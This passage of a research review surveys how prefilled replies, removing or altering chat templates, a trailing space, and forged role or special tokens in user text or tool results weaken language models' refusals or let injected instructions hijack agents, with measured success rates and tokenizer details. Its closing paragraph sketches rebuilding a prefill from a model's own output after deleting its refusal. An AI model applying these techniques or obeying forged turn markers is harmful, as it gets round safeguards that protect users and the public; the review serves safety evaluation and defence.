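So in these models, much of the decision to refuse seems to form at the few tokens before the reply. If a tester removes those tokens, the decision has to form at other positions, where the model was rarely trained to make it. This second claim is an inference, because Leong and colleagues kept the template in place throughout these experiments.

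Jiang and colleagues tested models with another model's template as well as with no template. Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer to none of the 520 requests in its own template and to about 1% in the templates of two other models. Mistral-7B refused more often in the other templates than in its own. Only Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, did much worse. If refusals depended on exact tokens, a wrong template should reduce them about as much as a missing one. For most of these models, any recognisable sign of a conversation seems to be enough to trigger refusals. However, the models had probably seen other formats in their training data, which would produce the same pattern.

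### What the 2024 studies measured

Jiang and colleagues counted harmful replies both by the absence of refusal phrases and with a judge model, Meta's Llama-Guard-2. The table compares the default condition to raw completion without any control tokens and to the prefill "Sure, here is" inside the full template.

| Model | Default, no refusal phrase | Default, judged harmful | Raw, no refusal phrase | Raw, judged harmful | Prefill, judged harmful |
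|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6% | 3.7% | 90.6% | 40.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0% | 22.9% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 50.0% | 84.2% |

Raw completion weakened refusals in all four models, and the stock prefill weakened them more. Llama-3's refusals weakened more than those of the older Llama-2. The researchers also ran the test on one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, through Microsoft's Azure service, where the judged rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. They could not run it on Claude or Gemini because those models' interfaces gave them no way to drop the template.

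Raw completion can also strengthen other attacks. Prompts from an automated jailbreak generator got harmful answers from Llama-2 on 7.3% of requests with the chat template and 83.3% without it. Removing the template without using these prompts got harmful answers on only 12.7% of requests, so a modest rate for raw completion alone does not show that a model is safe without its template.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier sign of the problem in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They compared chat mode, where the input has the markers Llama 2 expects around a user's instruction, with text mode, where it doesn't. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 400 harmful requests in DirectHarm4, a set they wrote, and counted only replies that GPT-4 gave the highest score for harm. The model gave such replies to 11.8% and 16.3% of requests in two text-mode formats, and to 2.8% and 4.8%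 in the corresponding chat-mode formats. Adding Meta's recommended safety instructions in chat mode brought the rate to zero.

The gap appeared on DirectHarm4, which Lyu and colleagues built from categories of request that models tend to comply with, but not on AdvBench, the older set that Jiang and colleagues used. On AdvBench, the same model's rate was 0.2% or less in every format. A tester who used only AdvBench and this strict scoring rule would have concluded that text mode is harmless for Llama 2.

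Fine-tuning on harmless data widened the gap. After training in chat mode on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model gave harmful answers to 11.0% of the DirectHarm4 requests in chat mode and about 34% in text mode. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. This assumes that the model's owner controls the input format at deployment, but nobody controls it once the weights are public.

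### One extra space

A template can also fail when it is complete. An error in another experiment led Lin and colleagues to notice that adding a single space after the template changed how Vicuna replied to harmful requests. They tested the space on eight openly available models of about 7 billion parameters and reported that it worked on six.

The size of the increase varied widely among the six models. The share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna, from 36% to 100% for Guanaco, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% for Mistral. Falcon, which rarely refused to begin with, went from 73% to 84%. MPT still refused most requests, going from 15% to 21%. Llama 2 stayed at zero and Llama 3 rose to 3%. The effect also appeared beyond the smallest models, with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna going from 1% to 72%.

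This happens because of how software splits text into tokens. In English text, a space usually merges with the word after it, so it is rarely a token on its own. Lin and colleagues split 10,000 samples of web text with each model's tokenizer and found that a lone space most often came before a number. When the input ends with a lone space, a model therefore tends to produce a number next and write a numbered list instead of a refusal. Llama 2 may be protected because it already begins every reply with a space. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, one with a space before each answer. With a space appended to the input, the attack success rate was 99% for the version trained without the spaces and 23% for the version trained with them, though other punctuation marks still worked on the latter.

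Strictly, a space after the assistant's marker is a one-token prefill. It differs from other prefills because an engineer could add it by mistake and never notice.

### When the reply is neither a refusal nor an answer

Without its chat template, a model may well treat a question as the first line of a document. For example, if a tester sends a bare harmful question, the model might write five more questions on the same subject, as if it were continuing an exam paper. The model has then neither refused nor helped. This kind of response seldom occurs in ordinary chat.

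Every reply belongs to one of three groups, so for any set of requests

refusals + harmful answers + other replies = 100%

Counting the replies that contain no refusal phrase gives the sum of harmful answers and other non-refusals. In the default condition, there are few other non-refusals, so the count is close to the true rate of harmful answers. For Vicuna, the count is 5.6% and the judge's rate is 3.7%. In raw completion, they are 90.6% and 40.4%. If every reply that the judge called harmful also lacked a refusal phrase, then about 9% of Vicuna's raw-completion replies were refusals, about 40% were harmful answers, and about 50% were something else.

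Jiang and colleagues don't break down that last half. It could include continued lists and other off-topic text, but also harmful answers that the judge missed. The stock prefill left a much smaller gap on the same model, 98.5% by refusal phrases against 89.4% by the judge. This makes sense, since a prefill points the model towards an answer, which a bare request doesn't do. Counting refusal phrases makes the two inputs look almost equally effective on Vicuna, at 98.5% for the prefill and 90.6% for raw completion, but by the judge's scores the prefill was about twice as effective.

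A judge model avoids this error but makes another. It labels off-topic replies as not harmful, the same label it gives refusals. Budathoki and colleagues saw this in a small test on 40 harmful prompts. They erased the internal direction linked to refusal in a distilled Llama model, expecting more harmful answers, but the attack success rate fell from 35% to 20%. Repetitive or off-topic replies rose from one to nine, and the researchers attributed the lower rate to this loss of coherence.

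The low or falling rates in their HarmBench results are ambiguous in the same way. Gemma's 14.5% on bare requests may mean that it refuses well without a template or that it often drifts off topic. Qwen's fall from 48.8% without role markers to 32.1% on the bare request may mean that it began refusing again or that it drifted off topic more often. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a tester would have to report refusals and other replies separately, with a rule for sorting them.

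The distinction matters because a person with the weights can run the model again. If a model had a 40% chance of answering harmfully on each independent try, five tries would produce at least one harmful answer 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. But a model that drifts off the subject half the time still offers much less protection than one that refuses half the time for a reason that would make it refuse again.

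### Newer models, and the evidence compared with prefilling

Some models released after the first studies still refuse less without the template. In the 2026 measurements, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B lost a good part of their refusals, while Gemma-2-2B lost few. All three date from 2024, have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and lack a reasoning stage. None of the studies above tested raw completion on the large reasoning models released since, such as gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2 Thinking. The closest result is from the prefilling study by Struppek and colleagues, in which gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers more often when it skipped its reasoning, even without a prefill. That test kept most of the template.

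The evidence on prefilling is stronger than the evidence on removing the template. Struppek and colleagues tested prefilling on 50 models, with two judges and a matched baseline. The three studies of template removal cover seven open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and used a single judge model for each test set and no matched budget of repeated attempts. They agree on the direction of the effect for six of the seven models. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods directly, and a stock prefill beat raw completion on every open-weight model.

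Raw completion probably also lowers answer quality more. Untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 20.3% of the GSM8K problems in the simplest chat format that Lyu and colleagues tried, 15.3% in the simplest text format and 9.1% in another text format. The appended space had a smaller effect, with Lin and colleagues seeing only a small drop in Mistral's mathematics performance. None of these studies compared the quality of harmful answers with and without the template, as Struppek and colleagues did for prefilled and abliterated models, so it is unclear how much quality a user loses on the requests that matter for safety.

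## Imitated role tokens: user text that poses as turn markers

An imitated role token is text in the user's message that copies or resembles a role marker. It can make one message pass for several turns, such as a harmless question followed by an instruction that appears to come from the system. Prefills and raw completion instead change what surrounds the user's message.

An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, reads web pages, emails and files into the same input string as the conversation. This lets anyone who writes one of those documents, not only the user, forge a turn marker.

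### Three ways a marker can reach the model

When a user types the text of a role token, the software that prepares the input may convert it into the real control token, and the model then receives exactly what it would receive at a genuine turn boundary. The software may instead split the text into ordinary tokens, so the model receives only a lookalike. A user with full-string access can write the real control token directly, which involves no forgery.

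Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, use Qwen3's twelve-character turn-opening marker as an example. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, can encode the marker as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text, so a reader can't tell from a log of the conversation which one the model received.

### How the tokenizer decides

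A tokenizer normally searches the text for strings on its list of added tokens, converts each match into a single token, and splits everything else into ordinary pieces. It has no information about who wrote the text, so if a company's software inserts a customer's message into the chat template and then tokenizes the whole string, any marker the customer typed becomes a real one. Zhan and colleagues confirmed this for six markers in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, in both user messages and tool results.

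Hugging Face's tokenizers have a setting, split_special_tokens, that encodes strings matching special tokens as ordinary text. It is off by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The software developer Willison (2024) dates the setting to August 2023 in his blog post *20th August 2024* and notes that many implementations fail to separate real markers from typed ones. A company has to apply the setting only to untrusted text, because otherwise the tokenizer would also split the template's genuine markers. Some hosted services avoid the problem by rejecting requests that contain reserved strings.

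The setting affects only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Developers often register other control tokens, such as those around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, as ordinary added tokens. The tokenizer still converts these into single tokens when the setting is on, and it gives no error message.

### The survey of 400 models

To find out how common this gap is, Zhan and colleagues went through Hugging Face's text-generation models in order of downloads until they had 400 with a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded every added token with the setting off and on, and recorded which stayed whole. They counted a token only if typing its string inside a message put the real token into the formatted input.

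The 400 models share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, which cover 255 models (64%), the setting left at least one token for tools or reasoning intact. The number of such tokens ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10, Kimi K2 Thinking had 7 and the Qwen3 models had 6, while Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss had none.

The setting missed a role marker in only four of the 400 models, but it works only if the company turns it on. The gap is larger for the markers that agents use to read outside text.

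*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports a separate survey, which started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories and kept the 256 that had a chat template, a control token and a tokenizer that loaded safely. In 56.2% of these, at least one control token was not registered as special. The two surveys' percentages measure slightly different things, but both suggest that the gap affects more than half of popular chat models.

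Filters designed for other purposes also miss some markers. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines Handlebars, a common tool for filling text into prompts. By default, it rewrites certain characters to make text safe for web pages. This broke up every role marker built from angle brackets but left those built from colons or heading symbols unchanged.

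### How much the real token matters

Zhan and colleagues also measured how much of a forged marker's effect comes from the reserved token and how much from its text. Their tests concern hijacked instructions, not refusals. Each case in their main benchmark, InjecAgent, pairs a user's task with a tool result that contains an attacker's hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool.

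The researchers kept the text of each forged marker the same and changed only its encoding. Splitting a marker adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the input, which could affect the model in itself. They therefore made a matched condition that keeps the real tokens and splits ordinary words elsewhere until the input has the same length. The value of the real token is then

gap = success rate with real tokens, length matched − success rate with split markers

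The table gives success rates for the cases where the hidden instruction is to call a harmful tool. In the last column, the attacker wrote the role labels in plain words.

| Model | Real tokens | Real tokens, length matched | Split markers | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
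| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The gap is about 58 to 60 percentage points for three of the models and 8 points for Qwen3-8B, which seems to recognise the marker from its text. Capitalising one letter of the split marker lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 39 points and changed the other models' rates by less than 10 points. When the researchers turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning stage, its rate with split markers fell to 35.8%, while its rate with real tokens rose slightly. The model apparently needs its reasoning to detect a new turn from the text alone.

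A likely explanation for the large gaps is that control tokens appear only at real turn boundaries in chat training, so models learn to treat them as reliable signals. The chat versions of three models preferred the real marker more strongly than their base versions did, which fits this explanation.

Lookalike text can still work. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models identify the speaker partly by writing style, and that style outweighs the role markers when the two conflict. This is compatible with the large gaps in the table, because Zhan and colleagues held the text, and so its style, constant. They also searched over 100 alternative spellings per model for ones that worked after the tokenizer had split every real marker. The best spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. Splitting the markers therefore helps against simple forgeries, but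 it doesn't stop an attacker who searches for alternative spellings.

The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete multi-step tasks, where it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B. Rashidi's tests also measured hijacking rather than refusals, and the results differed widely between hosted models. With unfiltered text, GPT-4.1 mini followed the injected instruction in 96% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

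### Effects on refusals

*Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest study here to measure refusals. The researchers put the token that separates the user's input from the model's output inside the user's message, followed by "Sure, here is" and the request. They tested this on Mixtral, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Applied directly to harmful requests, the technique raised the attack success rate by an average of 53 percentage points. Added to four existing attack methods, it raised the average rate by 18 to 55 points. It lowered the rate in two of the 20 combinations of method and model, both with a method that uses long, hand-written prompts.

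These results don't isolate the effect of the marker, because the forged turn also contained an agreeable opener, which weakens refusals on its own when used as a prefill. The researchers scored replies against a list of refusal phrases, a method that tends to overcount harmful answers. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its GPT models, so the researchers used the tokens declared for GPT-2 and couldn't confirm that the newer models recognised them. The GPT results may therefore show the effect of text that only looks like a token the model recognises.

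Shen, Xiao and colleagues ran a much larger test in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (April 2026). They tested the chat template by fuzzing, a software-testing method that makes many automatic changes to an input and keeps the ones that cause failures. In each of 100 rounds, the program changed one or more parts of the template and sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench through the new version. It also checked the model's accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions to avoid favouring templates that made the model useless.

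Across twelve open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the best altered template for each model got harmful answers to an average of 90.5% of requests. Using the five best templates together raised this to 98.2%. With the unchanged template, the rate was below 3% for eleven of the models and 11.7% for DeepSeek-7B. The altered templates lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1%, whereas removing the template lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 30%.

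The researchers also tested each kind of change separately on Llama-2-7B, which answered none of the requests with its normal template.

| Part of the template changed | Best template | Five best templates |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 28.8% | 51.9% |
| Invented earlier messages | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Role markers | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| Tokens that separate turns | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| Start of the reply | 55.6% | 73.3% |
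| All of these | 95.6% | 100% |

Changing only the role markers, for example by labelling the user's request as a system message, had the smallest effect. Changing the tokens that separate turns worked about as well as changing the start of the reply, for example with a prefill. This is surprising because, in the ChatBug study, Llama-3-8B refused almost every request in two other models' templates. The two studies used different models and methods. ChatBug used a few fixed formats, while Shen and colleagues searched 100 for the best one.

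That search also makes the rates hard to compare with the baseline. The program chose the best templates using the same requests on which the study reports its results, while the normal template was not selected this way. Testing the chosen templates on new requests would give a fairer estimate. The scoring rule, which looks for phrases typical of refusals and of compliance, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 520 replies and wrongly marked about 8% of the harmless ones as harmful. These errors are too small to explain rates above 90%.

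In all of these tests on open-weight models, the researchers had access to the full input string and edited the template itself, so they did not imitate any role tokens. Only a preliminary test on five commercial models put the altered templates inside the user's message. With 100 requests and 50 rounds per model, the best single template succeeded on 40% of requests for Qwen-Plus, 51% for DeepSeek-Chat, 55% for GPT-4, 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Together, the five best templates succeeded on between 80% and 100% of requests.

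The study gives no rates for these models under ordinary requests, so the size of the increase is unknown. The injected templates could also contain false system messages, invented dialogue and agreeable openers. Outsiders can't see how each company's tokenizer handled the markers. *MetaBreak* (2025) also used special tokens to attack refusals, on four open-weight models and seven hosted services, so researchers have treated this as a problem for hosts as well as for people who run the weights themselves.

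Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues compared real control tokens with the same text split into ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues found large gaps for hijacked instructions, which makes it plausible that refusals also depend on the encoding, but these studies can't establish whether they do.

### Who is exposed to forged markers

There are two ways to decide whether imitated role tokens need a separate test for open-weight models, each based on a different assumption about who the attacker is.

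An attacker who runs the model on their own machine has no reason to forge role markers, because they can write a false instruction in the system message, invent earlier replies or prefill the next one. A forged assistant marker followed by an agreeable opener produces nearly the same input as a prefill, except that a hosted service usually closes the turn after it, so the opener becomes part of a false history instead of the start of the next reply. A model that refuses under forged markers may still comply when someone writes the real ones, so a good result would be weak evidence about what a local user can do. On this view, tests of prefills and edited templates already cover the risk.

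The other reading starts with businesses that serve open-weight models to customers. These customers usually have message access, so forging a marker may be their only way to imitate another speaker. Outsiders who write web pages or emails have even less access, but they can target anyone whose agent reads their text, including a person running an agent on their own computer, who is then the victim rather than the attacker.

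A separate test of forged turn markers adds little when the question is whether a downloaded model will help its own user do harm. The test matters a good deal for a business that hosts the model, but the result depends on the tokenizer settings as well as the weights. Two companies could serve identical weights and get very different attack success rates because only one of them splits special tokens in user text. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend that studies of template attacks report the token IDs along with the text.

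The developer still has some influence over the outcome, because it writes the configuration file that declares which tokens are special. The setting covers all tool and reasoning tokens in the Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss configurations, so other developers could close this gap without retraining their models.

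## Who reports results under these inputs today

A developer can run all three kinds of test on its model files before publishing them, so there is no technical obstacle to including the results in a safety report. Two outside groups, FAR.AI and Anthropic, have published such results for leading open-weight models of 2026, and both tested prefills. FAR.AI ran the study of 50 models, and Anthropic competes with the company whose model it tested. Their results don't show whether the developers ran the same tests, or what the model cards of gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer contain.

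### Not tested and not stated

A safety report can give a number for a test condition, mention the test without a number, state that the developer didn't run it, or leave it out. When a report leaves a test out, this section lists the result as "not stated", because the developer may have run the test without reporting it.

A lack of published prefill results is weak evidence that a developer didn't run the test if developers who test tend to keep the numbers private, which they have a reason to do when the numbers are bad. As an invented example, if 50 of 100 developers tested prefills before release and 5 of those published the results, 45 of the 95 that published nothing (47%) would still have run the test.

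In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could get around the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, replied that its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal evaluations, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report on the BBC's coverage. Moonshot's statement is hard to interpret because it gives neither the rate nor the input format. Mindgard withheld the essential details of its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it used any of the three inputs.

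Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. A delay like this is good evidence that a developer planned tests before release, but it doesn't show which inputs the developer tested.

Developers also publish results that measure ability rather than refusals. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently verified the scores, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

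The two kinds of result fit together in a simple product:

P(useful help) = P(model tries to help) × P(it succeeds | it tries)

Prefills, raw completion and forged markers raise the first factor. Leaving data out of training lowers the second, and no input format can give a model knowledge it never acquired. OpenAI's pre-release work fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm also concerned the second factor. A developer could reasonably argue that the first factor matters less when the second is low. Moonshot's figures support that argument only weakly, because they cover only hacking, and a fall from 90.5% to 81.0% leaves most of that ability in place.

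### FAR.AI on DeepSeek and Kimi

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model blocked every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official API.

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Time the attack took | Success rate |
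|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt already public | User message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User message, system message and start of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The prefill needed the most access and time but did no better than the other two. For this model, testing one strong jailbreak prompt in the default condition would have led a developer to the same conclusion as testing prefills. The result is stronger evidence against reporting only direct requests than for adding a prefill test. The public jailbreak was written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged, so testing attacks already in circulation would have exposed the problem.

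The researchers ran the attacks through DeepSeek's API, where prefilling is a documented feature, so they didn't need the weights. The attacks also got past any filters DeepSeek had on that route, while someone running the model locally would face only the trained refusals.

The published account leaves out how many requests the researchers used, how many times they tried each one, and how they judged the replies. The number of attempts could matter for the 100% block rate, because repeated attempts led several models in the 50-model study to answer more harmful requests. The researchers also report that the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, unlike gpt-oss-120b in the earlier study, but they give no figures.

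FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November 2026 as *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), focuses more on prefilled replies. The researchers found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, which covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

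This result is harder to achieve than a high any-strategy rate because the same fixed opening worked for nearly every request. However, "up to" gives the top of a range, so the average may be lower. In the earlier study, the older Kimi K2 Thinking was also vulnerable to a single prefill strategy, which suggests that the weakness carried over from one generation to the next.

Given these numbers, Moonshot's reply to Mindgard also settles little. That exchange concerned earlier Kimi models, but a developer of K3.1 Pro could truthfully report a 99.7% refusal rate on direct requests, and readers would have no way of knowing that prefilling a few words of the reply reverses that result.

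### Anthropic on GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that one of these techniques, a deceptive prompt casting the model as an autonomous attacker, succeeded 64% of the time, and another, a prefill in the reasoning stage, 92%.

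On this model, the safeguards stopped about one attempt in three with the deceptive prompt but only about one in twelve with the prefill. A safety report that used only the deceptive prompt would have overstated how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic also abliterated the model, which cut its refusal rate to 6%, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, whose rate fell to 14%. The prefill was therefore nearly as effective as editing the weights, although non-refusal rate and attack success rate aren't quite the same measure.

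Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. Tom's Hardware points out that the company sells closed models, was calling for regulation, and was preparing to list its shares when it published them. This is a reason for caution about the numbers, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the test, so a false figure would be easy to expose. Twelve days before Anthropic published, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That finding supports Anthropic's account of what the model can do but has no bearing on the bypass rates.

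Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The safeguards are the models' trained refusals, the classifiers that screen requests and replies, and the limits on what API customers can write, such as the block on prefills for Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker faces in practice, because users can remove every safeguard outside the model from GLM-5.3 but not from Claude. But it doesn't show how well the two companies trained their models to refuse. For that, Anthropic would have to prefill its own models with the classifiers off and publish how often the attacks succeed.

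How much the bypass rate matters depends on what the model can do after the bypass. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. A 92% bypass rate is therefore more serious for GLM-5.3 than it would be for either of those models, at least for this kind of attack. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their own systems.

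### Public rankings

Two organisations publish safety scores for many models, which could in principle fill gaps in developers' reports. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public test sets with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out contested areas such as bias.

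The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, and gives more weight to refusals. Without the compliance rate, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, and tests closed models through their developers' own services. These are the conditions a motivated person would face in each case. A gap in results between an open and a closed model can therefore come from refusal training, the closed model developer's filters, or both.

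Artificial Analysis runs the models locally with full-string access, so it could apply all three inputs to every open-weight model it tests. However, some closed services reject prefills and few let customers drop the template, so testers who want to use the same attacks on open and closed models will tend to choose ones that work as ordinary messages. The index's score is therefore evidence about the three inputs only to the extent that its adversarial techniques include them. Even if they do, a composite score would average very poor results under prefills with good results on direct requests, so readers would need to see the prefill results separately.

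The AI safety startup Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it gets its attacks from public competitions. For chemical and biological weapons, it tests 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that the safeguards break within one attempt. These categories describe the length of the conversation, so they leave open whether an attack can set the start of a reply. Since the attacks come from public competitions, a person can probably send them as messages.

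The one-attempt measure can also make a model look safer than it is against a persistent user. Google's closed model Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is about 59% (1 − 0.943¹⁵). Real attempts would probably succeed somewhat less often, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can make thousands of attempts.

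Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, comes closest to testing imitated role markers. With 15 attacks allowed, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica, a news site. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. These passages resemble forged turn markers, but a hidden instruction can work without one, and the benchmark measures how often agents are hijacked, not how often they refuse requests. For an open-weight model, the result may also depend on whether the host's tokenizer splits special tokens in outside text.

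Kolter's intended reader is a business that hosts an open-weight model itself and wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The default condition is the right test for that reader, but it is less informative about how the model responds to a user who tries to get around its refusals.

### Government assessments and independent audits

Government testers have focused on what open-weight models can do. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, four days before the planned release of the model's weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable U.S. models reached step 28.5.

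The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The published account mentions no prefills, inputs without the chat template or forged role markers. It describes the tasks but not the input format, so it is unclear whether the testers used only ordinary inputs. If they did, a prefill would have had few refusals to remove on these tasks, and ordinary inputs were enough to expose the problem.

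The testers switched off system-level safeguards on the U.S. closed models to measure their full ability, so the step counts don't show how those models' safeguards compare with Kimi K3's.

CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". That rating covers several properties together, so comparing it with Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 would require the attack success rate for each input separately.

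Independent auditors can go further, but their designs don't always isolate the effect of the input. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two deployments of the same model. Moonshot hosted one with the reasoning stage on and a filter active, and a third party hosted the other from the official weights with the reasoning stage off and no filter. This is a useful comparison of two products customers might buy, but because the host, reasoning stage and filter all change together, a difference in refusals can't be traced to any one of them. Turning off reasoning alone shifted the measured rates of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1.

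## Training models to refuse under these inputs, and what a better score shows

A developer who gets a bad prefill result before release can train the model further instead of publishing the number or holding back the weights. Nearly all published work on such training concerns prefills, where the cause of the weakness suggests a remedy. If the model has learned to refuse only in the first few tokens of a reply, the training data should include refusals that start later. This training lowers attack success rates, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. How much a reader can conclude from the lower rate depends on how closely the test resembled the training.

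### Replies that change course

An ordinary refusal example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal r. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* adds a harmful answer h and combines the three into "safety recovery examples". The researchers put the first k tokens of h in the assistant's turn and trained the model to continue with r. Each example looks like a set of instructions that breaks off mid-step and turns into a stock refusal. Ordinary training data almost never contains such text, so developers have to construct it.

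The researchers started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meta's own training pipeline isn't public, and trained it to reduce

loss = 0.2 × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

Each −log P term shrinks as the model gives the wanted text a higher probability. The first average covers 256 harmful triplets. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second average, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, so the term trains the model to keep its ordinary behaviour.

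With 5 prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rates of other attacks fell proportionally less, from 54.9% to 11.3% for repeated sampling with varied settings and from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that adds an optimised string to the user's message. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

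The training had used the same kind of text at lengths up to 100 tokens, so the test did not go beyond the lengths used in training.

### Longer openings

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested outside that range in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Safety-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to produce them, with an average length of over 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models with the beginning of these answers and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

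After a 500-token prefill, the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3%, down from about 90% after a 100-token prefill. The training still had a large effect after long prefills, but the effect weakened as they got longer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

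A local user who has none of a harmful answer can still build a 500-token prefill from the model's own output. If the model writes 80 useful tokens and then refuses, the user can delete the refusal, keep the 80 tokens as a prefill, and run the model again. If the model refuses less reliably as the prefill gets longer, each round is easier than the last.

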